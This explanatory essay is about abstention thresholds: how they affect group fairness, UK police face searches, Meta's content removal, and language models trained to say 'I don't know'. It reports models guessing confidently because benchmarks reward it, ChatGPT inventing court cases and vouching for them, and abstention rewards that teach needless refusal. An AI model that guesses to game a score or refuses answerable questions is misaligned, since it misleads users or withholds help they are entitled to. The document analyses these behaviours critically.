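Suppose a model's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of three groups. The curves have different centres, so that without abstention the model is right 80%, 60% and 40% of the time. The model now answers only when its confidence is at least 1. For every 1,000 cases in each group, the results are:

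| Accuracy without abstention | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 437 | 33 | 530 | 93% |
| 60% | 228 | 105 | 667 | 68% |
| 40% | 105 | 228 | 667 | 32% |

The gap between the top and bottom groups grows from 40 percentage points to 61. In the bottom group, the model becomes less accurate as it abstains more, because most of its confident answers there are wrong. If the bottom and middle groups each make up a tenth of the population, overall accuracy still rises from 74% to 87%, so a developer who checks only that figure will see an improvement.

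Jones and colleagues found that gaps between groups widened in all five of their datasets, which included photographs, chest X-rays and text. In some groups, accuracy fell as the model abstained more. The effect was strongest where the model had learned a misleading shortcut, such as judging a bird by its background. They also proved that, for symmetric margins of a common shape, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if the model is right more than half the time on that group, and lowers it if the model is right less often than that. When they trained models to be about equally accurate across groups before any abstention, abstaining helped every group.

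Unlike in this example, a higher threshold in face searches can never increase the number of false matches for any group, but it can increase a group's share of them. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would appear as the top match if the people in the search pictures had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as the people police arrest. In 1,000 searches for people outside the collection, software with no threshold would wrongly pick out about 470 White men and 40 Black women. With a threshold of 0.70, it would wrongly pick out about 38 White men and 12 Black women. Black women's share of the false matches would rise from 4% to 9%.

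The same calculation shows that whom police search for can matter more than the software's bias. If police ran equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women would make up 37% of the false matches at a threshold of 0.70, because most false matches are of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the picture.

### One month of fewer matches

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the laboratory's review had found more false matches in searches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's police forces, ordered a higher threshold. According to its documents, this greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56%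 to 14%. Forces complained of fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

At 25,000 searches a month, the change meant about 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000. The reversal was reasonable if most of the 10,500 lost results included the right person and hard to defend otherwise, but no published figure shows how many did. In the laboratory's test, even a threshold of 0.90 lost only about 8% of the correct matches, which suggests that many of the lost results were wrong. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed. Correct matches may score much lower in blurred frames from security cameras, in which case the higher threshold would have hidden many real suspects.

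Police could have taken a sample of solved cases and counted how often a match scoring between the two thresholds was the person they eventually identified. That would have shown them how many suspects the higher threshold lost for each false match it avoided, and they could have looked for a threshold in between.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. The Home Office says that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the collection. In the laboratory's results, it did so only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where at least 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the collection returned a false match. The rates in real searches could be quite different, because the police database is about 100 times as large as the test collection and has a different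 mix of people. A larger database gives each search more chances to find a lookalike.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept the bias. In principle, the police can reasonably answer that a match is only a lead, which officers check before acting. Protecting people from false matches then depends on those checks, and a low threshold gives officers more false matches to catch.

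### A new algorithm and an inspection

The Home Office responded to the published test by asking for an inspection and buying a different algorithm, while the police reissued their training and guidance. The old software came out in 2020, and its maker has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. So using an old product caused part of the conflict between reducing bias and keeping searches useful.

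The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested an algorithm from Idemia, intended for a new national face-matching service, on the same set of volunteers' photographs. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, across a range of thresholds, the algorithm found everyone who was in the collection and made no false matches for any group. Its scores use a different scale, so the thresholds can't be compared with the old ones. The Home Office plans to use the results to choose settings and train operators.

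A better algorithm can reduce false matches without losing correct ones, as better features did for the cow photographs. But a perfect score on clear pictures of 401 people doesn't measure how often the software will be wrong when police search for a blurred face among millions. Other modern software also still makes far more false matches for some groups than for others. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites research on the best system available in March 2025. That system made 358 false matches for West African women older than 65 for every one it made for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

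The new algorithm was due for operational testing in early 2026. In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's coverage, also describes serious weaknesses in the checks. Some investigators didn't know that a match was intelligence, not evidence. Some acted without making enough other enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that users had searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people.

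According to CaraComp, police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them (about 216,000) returned at least one possible match for officers to check. This figure may not measure the same thing as the earlier 56%, but it is not evidence that police have returned to the strict threshold.

Nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match. Wilding and Boffey report that, as of November 2025, forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee the forces, said the lack of known harm to individuals was "more by luck than design", according to the technology news site DIGIT. CaraComp lists missing records among the inspectors' findings, so the absence of recorded harm is weak evidence that there was none. If officers don't record why they became interested in someone,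 that person can't trace a visit from the police back to a face search.

Being questioned by mistake is a harm even without an arrest. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says officers in London detained him for 30 minutes after cameras that scan passers-by wrongly identified him. Those cameras are a different system from the custody search, but a false match in either can leave an innocent person having to prove who they are.

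### Meta asks for more confidence

At Meta, a false positive is a removed post that broke no rule. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2025 that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. He called this a trade-off and acknowledged that Meta would catch less of the harmful material.

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of posts a day. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been wrong, not counting action against large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025, mistakes in the United States had fallen by half. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

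A company that removes less content will make fewer mistakes even if its removals are no more accurate, as the trade publication Social Media Today pointed out. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better measure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide figures, more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the end of June 2026. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%, so removals have become more accurate, but perhaps only slightly.

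These figures allow a rough estimate of how many correct removals Meta gave up. Suppose it made 100 removals in the United States before the change, 20 of them mistaken, and then cut mistakes by 75%, to five. At 90% precision, it would now make 50 removals, 45 of them correct. Meta would have lost 35 correct removals to avoid 15 mistakes, or about two for each mistake avoided. If only ten of the original 100 were mistakes, it would have lost nine for each. The estimate is only a guide because it combines American mistakes with worldwide precision, but it suggests that much of the improvement came from removing less.

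Meta still makes many mistakes at the new precision. In *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, Nightingale reports over 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or more than half a million a day in total. A bug also more than doubled false positives for a very brief period at the end of that year, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

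Meta produces all these numbers itself. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label a sample of removed content, and that sometimes two people check each item and a third settles disagreements. The page says that reviewers make mistakes and that the measure covers most but not all enforcement actions.

### What people saw instead

Meta estimates prevalence to track what it failed to remove, which precision doesn't measure. Prevalence is the share of all content views on Meta's platforms that are views of violating content. For violent and graphic content on Facebook, it has roughly tripled since late 2024, but Meta has given a different explanation for almost every increase.

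| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
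| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Someone who sees 300 posts a day would see about 70 violent posts a year at the rate from the start of this period and about 220 at the rate from the end. Part of this increase may come from changes in measurement. Reviewers began to label samples differently in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta later announced that it would use AI to help measure prevalence from 2026. The most reliable comparison is therefore between late 2024 and early 2025, before these changes, when the share of violent posts rose by about 40%.

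The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose less over those months, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views. Meta attributes the rise to a burst of such posts in March. Prevalence rose again in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta attributed most of that increase to the new labelling. Meta's overviews of the next two reports, which cover the period to June 2026, give no figure for bullying and don't list it among the problems whose prevalence changed noticeably.

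An average over all views is also a poor measure of harm from bullying, because a hundred hostile posts about one teenager could devastate the teenager but would barely change the average.

### The threshold and everything else that changed

These numbers don't measure the effect of the higher threshold alone, because Meta made other changes in the same months. It switched off some automated systems that were making too many mistakes, gave others more information, and added layers of review before some removals. For less severe violations, it relied more on user reports before acting. Zuckerberg also announced looser rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Looser rules reduce both measured mistakes and measured prevalence, because some posts that once counted as violations no longer do.

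The bullying figures are probably the weakest evidence about the threshold. Meta appears to treat most bullying as a less severe violation, so for adults it largely stopped looking for such posts instead of requiring more confidence before removing them. The figures for violent content are more informative, since Meta attributed the increase in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes. When it adjusted its automatic detection later that year, the share of violent content fell by about a fifth. This is fairly good evidence that more cautious removal exposed people to more violent content, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the threshold.

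Meta could estimate the threshold's effect from its own records by having reviewers label a sample of posts with scores between the old threshold and the new one, using a single set of rules. Meta would then learn how many correct removals it gave up for each mistake it avoided, and how many people saw the posts that stayed up.

Meta still looked for bullying and other less severe material in order to hide it from teenagers. This lower threshold makes sense under Chow's rule if such posts harm teenagers more than adults. Meta has also found improvements that don't depend on the threshold. In the first half of 2026, it used language models to find nudity that its older systems had missed, and the share of Facebook views showing nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Worldwide precision was no lower at the end of that period than in late 2025.

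### Whose complaints count

The two organizations moved their thresholds in the same direction, but the people who benefited were in very different positions.

| | Police face searches | Removal of posts by Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears a false positive | Someone in the custody database whom police wrongly suspect | Someone whose permitted post disappears |
| Who bears the lost coverage | Investigators, and victims of crimes that stay unsolved | People who see or are the target of harmful posts |
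| Fallback | Other ways of identifying a suspect | Reports from users |
| Who could reverse the change | Police chiefs | Meta |

When the police threshold went up, officers immediately noticed that their searches were returning no matches, and they complained to the police chiefs who had set it. The people whom the higher threshold protected couldn't complain about its removal, because they didn't know that anyone had searched for a face like theirs. Some of their photographs shouldn't have been in the database, since inspectors found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted. The data protection regulator, the ICO, didn't know about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it said it was disappointed that nobody had told it, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

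This pressure would exist even if nobody wanted a biased system. Police notice a lost lead on the day of the search but may never learn of a false match, so an organization that responds to complaints will tend to loosen the threshold.

At Meta, the same imbalance favours a strict threshold. People whose posts disappear know about it and can appeal, and Meta reported fewer appeals after the change. Harm from the posts that stay up is spread over many viewers, most of whom don't know that a filter would once have caught those posts. Because Meta falls back on user reports, the target of a bullying post may have to see it and report it before Meta acts. An independent Oversight Board reviews Meta's content decisions and can recommend policy changes, but Meta decides whether to adopt them.

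The government now plans to take some of this control away from the police who run the searches. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a law on face recognition and an independent body with powers to monitor police use and enforce standards. The body could require forces to publish their threshold and justify any reduction. It would also need forces to record what happened to the people the software picked out, because otherwise it would hear mainly about searches that found nobody.

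## Language models trained and scored to say "I don't know"

Meta and the police could make their systems stricter by changing one number, because the software scores every post or face. A chatbot usually gives its user fluent prose without a score, so the choice between answering and saying "I don't know" has to be part of the model's behaviour. Developers shape that behaviour in training and judge it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than an equally knowledgeable one that abstains.

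### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual grading causes hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, to persist. A right answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. If the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores better however small $p$ is.

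OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. A random date is right one time in 365, so over 3,650 such questions a model that guesses would score about ten points more than one that abstains, and its roughly 3,640 false answers would not lower its score.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way, including tests of graduate-level science and of software repair. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate responses from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could get a lower rating than a fair response containing hallucinations.

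Grading explains why models keep guessing, but the gaps in their knowledge come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn, so it has to have seen each one. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues proved that a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of all birthdays wrong. The result uses facts seen once because their share is a good estimate of how much is missing from the data.

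The proof assumes that the model's probabilities match the training data overall, as pretraining encourages. It doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, did arithmetic and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though few people would want to use it.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose taking $t/(1-t)$ points off for a wrong answer, while a right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering then has an expected score of

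$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, that is, when $p > t$. This is Chow's rule with a rejection priced at $d = 1-t$.

| Confidence threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
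| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer at the first three settings and abstain at the last. (The published article gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Some school and university entrance exams have long taken marks off for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that each question's instructions should state the threshold $t$, and that existing benchmarks should adopt the rule. They expect a separate hallucination test to have little influence while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. A model that isn't told the penalty has to settle on one level of caution, which will suit some penalties and not others. Stating the penalty lets one model do well under all of them by saying "I don't know" whenever its chance of being right is below $t$.

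An auditor can check for this by asking the same questions at several thresholds. At $t = 0.9$, a model that follows the rule should be right on more than 90% of the questions it still answers. If it is right on only 70%, it is overconfident, and a stated threshold won't protect its users much. Later training can create this problem. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

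### Two points of accuracy for 49 points of error

OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher than the newer model on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. But out of 1,000 questions, the newer model gives 20 fewer right answers and 490 fewer wrong ones. If the two models know roughly the same facts, only about 4% of o4-mini's answers to the 510 extra questions it attempted were right, so those answers were nearly pure guesswork.

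The newer model is still a poor source of facts of this kind. It was wrong on 26 of every 48 questions it answered, a selective risk of 54%, compared with 76% for o4-mini. If a correct answer earned 1 point and an error lost 1, it would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −51. A program that always output "I don't know" would score zero. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since the models differ in much more than their willingness to abstain.

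SimpleQA is hard for small models working from memory. The best models now answer far more of its questions correctly, but they still differ widely in how often they guess.

### What a hallucination rate measures

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes the most prominent current comparison, using its AA-Omniscience v1.1 benchmark of 3,000 open-answer questions on subjects that include law, health, business and software (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). In late October 2026, hallucination rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

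These figures do not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of questions wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

so the questions a model gets right don't count at all. The rate measures what a model does when it lacks the full answer. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy. If it answered 68% of the questions correctly, which was the highest figure for any model in late October, it was wrong on 59% of the other 32%, or about 19% of all questions.

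A model can have a high hallucination rate and few errors. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the other 100 wrong, its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declines to answer. A model that gets 100 right and 180 wrong and declines 720 has a rate of only 20%, yet it makes nearly twice as many errors. The rate can even rise when a model improves. If a model with 500 right answers, 100 wrong ones and 400 abstentions learns the answers to 300 of the questions it had declined, it still makes 100 errors, but its rate rises from 20% to 50%.

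Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the rule above with $t = 0.5$. From the accuracy, rates and net scores, one can estimate what each model did with 1,000 questions and how it would have scored under other penalties.

| Per 1,000 questions | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
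| Right | 480 | 580 | 653 |
| Wrong | 21 | 46 | 173 |
| Score with no penalty | 480 | 580 | **653** |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 459 | **534** | 480 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 418 | **441** | 133 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | **293** | 164 | −907 |

Each of the three models is best for some penalty on wrong answers. Opus gives 73 more right answers than Carbon but also 127 more wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Argon overtakes Carbon once the harm is about four times the good. Nobody told the models the penalties, and they might have answered differently had they known, so the table compares their default behavior, not the best they could do.

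The results also depend on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon on the earlier version of the benchmark. Four weeks later, Argon's rate on the new version was 4%. For the new version, the firm had removed questions that were too easy or already public and revised ambiguous or faulty ones. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra hardly changed between versions, from 51% to 50%.

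A lower rate doesn't always mean lower accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%, and slightly higher accuracy. As with the cow photographs, a better model can improve on both measures. But the rate has not fallen steadily. GPT-6.2 Astra's was 59%, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the benchmark.

The firm has partly adopted the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues wanted. Its main leaderboard gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Even though accuracy has twice the weight, an extra guess raises the combined score for a model with Carbon's results only if its chance of being right is above about 58%. For a model with Opus's results, the chance must be above about 84%. Carbon's hallucination rate is measured over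 only the 420 questions it didn't get right, while accuracy is measured over all the questions, so a wrong answer changes the hallucination rate more than a right answer changes the accuracy.

### How developers train abstention

The simplest method is to add examples of "I don't know" to the fine-tuning data, but the examples have to match what the particular model knows. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) describes asking a model each question in a training set, comparing its responses with the correct answers, and then training it to express certainty on the questions it got right and uncertainty on the others. Copying refusals from another model would not work as well, because the two models don't know the same things. Training on the correct answer to every question can also backfire. Kalai and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on new facts at first reduced hallucinations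 and later increased them.

Reinforcement learning can instead reward an abstention more than a wrong answer and less than a right one. A common form has the model attempt the same question several times and makes the attempts with above-average reward more likely. If eight attempts include two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know", the abstention becomes more likely only if its reward is above the average for all eight.

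- If right answers earn 1 and everything else earns 0, the average is 0.25. The "I don't know" is below average, and training discourages it as much as it discourages the wrong answers.
- If wrong answers earn −1, the average is −0.375. The "I don't know" still earns 0 but is now above average, so training encourages it.

With six right answers, one wrong one and one "I don't know", the average score under the second scheme is 0.625, and training discourages the abstention. So the model learns to abstain on questions where its wrong answers outnumber its right ones. The model can't learn this if it never says "I don't know" during training, which is one reason to begin with fine-tuning examples.

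*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a three-level reward of this kind. Across four sets of knowledge questions, the reward reduced hallucinations by more than a quarter compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

These rewards can also teach a model to refuse too much. Suppose a model knows 450 of 1,000 facts about a subject. If it can tell which ones it knows, it should answer those and decline the rest. If it can't, every answer has a 45% chance of being right, and with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the best policy is to decline the whole subject. The model then avoids 550 errors but loses 450 right answers. Abstaining earns the same reward whether or not the model knows the answer, so the reward gives it no direct reason to separate what it knows from its guesses.

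Developers can detect needless refusals by making the model answer the questions it declined and counting how many it gets right. Comparing OpenAI's two models gives a rough estimate. If o4-mini's extra answers match what gpt-5-thinking-mini would have produced, only about 4% of the newer model's abstentions were needless. That is a very good tradeoff, but SimpleQA contains only short questions of one type, and a model could be much worse at judging its own knowledge on other kinds of questions.

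### Reasoning and questions with no answer

Many recent models reason at length before answering, but the evidence is mixed on whether this helps them abstain. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* found that the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined questions more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, perhaps because reasoning helped them recognize questions they couldn't answer.

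By contrast, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. It tested 20 models on questions that nobody could properly answer as asked, such as those that left out a necessary fact or assumed something false. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. A carefully written instruction to the model helped but didn't solve the problem.

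The two tests require different skills. A SimpleQA question has an answer that the model may or may not remember. A maths problem with a missing number looks like thousands of solvable problems from training, in which producing a number was the only way to earn a reward. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) supports this explanation. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the rate at which models declined unanswerable problems by more than 80%. Making a tenth of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the ability to decline, with little loss on solvable problems.

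So the rewards seem to be the cause, rather than reasoning itself. o4-mini almost never abstained and gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half the questions, though both are reasoning models. All of these studies used models that are more than a year old, and developers may have changed their training since.

Some evidence suggests that learned abstention carries over to new subjects. *R-Tuning* reports that the skill extended to tasks outside its training data, and the models trained on unanswerable maths problems also became better at declining factual questions they couldn't answer. This is encouraging because no developer can write refusal examples for every topic. But a model that declines more often on a new subject may just have become more likely to decline any question, without learning where its knowledge ends. Telling the two apart requires measuring how many questions it declines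 that it could have answered correctly.

### Checking the evidence with a second model

Developers can also leave the language model as it is and use a separate program to decide whether to release its answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) does this for scientific claims. A language model splits a claim into conditions, such as which patients it covers and which treatment they received. A smaller model then compares each condition with sentences from the scientific literature and estimates how strongly they support or contradict it. The system treats a claim as refuted if the evidence contradicts any essential condition, and as supported only if the evidence backs all of them, because the researchers assume that endorsing a false claim is worse than rejecting a true one.

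The confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction for any essential condition, and the system abstains if the score is below a threshold. Across six language models and two sets of questions, abstaining on low-confidence cases reduced errors substantially and made more difference than the choice of model, which changed accuracy only modestly.

The score has a weakness, though, on one of the two tasks, answering biomedical questions. The system says "yes" if the evidence supports at least one essential condition and contradicts none. Suppose a question has three essential conditions, with gaps of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.02. The confidence is the largest gap, 0.95, so the system answers "yes" at almost any threshold, even though it has practically no evidence for two of the conditions. Using the smallest gap would be more cautious, but the system would then abstain more often.

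### A separate threshold for each group of questions

A single threshold can keep the average error rate low while people who ask harder questions get a much higher one. Suppose a model's answers are wrong 2% of the time on easy questions and 18% on hard ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is 10%, which might be the most its operators allow, but anyone who asks only hard questions faces an error rate of 18%. If hard questions rise to 80% of the total, the average rises to 14.8%, although the model hasn't changed.

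Conformal methods, like the one COMPOSER uses to reject unfamiliar patients, can also use held-back examples to find a threshold that keeps errors within a limit. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on three small open models answering multiple-choice questions. With one threshold for all questions, errors exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of questions changed moderately. Salem and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each group of questions, grouped by subject and difficulty.

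Each group needs enough labelled examples of its own. To be 95% sure that an error rate is below 10%, the operators need at least 29 answered examples with no mistakes. To be 95% sure about five groups at once, they need to be 99% sure about each one, which takes at least 44 such examples per group. Fifty groups need at least 66 each, or 3,300 in total, and more if the model makes any mistakes.

If a question fails its own group's threshold, the system tries the threshold of a broader group. This could let errors back in, because the leftover questions are harder than average. The method therefore sets the broader threshold using only those questions.

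On a set of school science questions, two of the three models stayed within the limit for every group in all 500 trials, but they answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer questions than with a single threshold. Grouping by difficulty mattered most, since without it violations went back up to 11% of trials. On MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark, the method either made the models decline every question or, in one case, left some groups slightly over the limit. The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the held-back ones within each group, so the researchers had to set the thresholds again after a change in how the prompts were written.

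Group thresholds avoid the problem that Jones and colleagues found, in which abstention raises average accuracy but lowers accuracy for some groups. But they can leave some groups with fewer answers. If the model is weak in one language, it will have to abstain more often to keep wrong answers rare, so people who use that language will get fewer answers than other users do.

### From wrong answers to harm

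All these tests count errors equally, whether the error is a wrong date in a quiz or a wrong dose of a drug. Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They accept that benchmark thresholds will be somewhat arbitrary. A hospital or law firm can choose a threshold that suits its own questions, because it knows more about them.

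Confident errors have caused some documented harm. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. If it had answered "I don't know", he might have checked a legal database, though he could have done that anyway.

Benchmark results can be a poor guide to what happens when people use a model. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. The study didn't vary how often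 the models abstained, but it gives a reason to doubt that halving benchmark errors would halve the harm.

The effect of an abstention also depends on what happens next. A model with access to the web can search for what it doesn't remember, although, as Kalai and colleagues point out, the usual grading still rewards a guess if the search fails. When the model has no other way to find the answer, the user has to decide what to do. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together and gets "I don't know" might phone a pharmacist, ask another chatbot that guesses more often, or take both pills. A benchmark records the same abstention in each case. To find out which response is most common, a company would have to give different users models that were identical except for their thresholds for abstaining, and track what the users did next.
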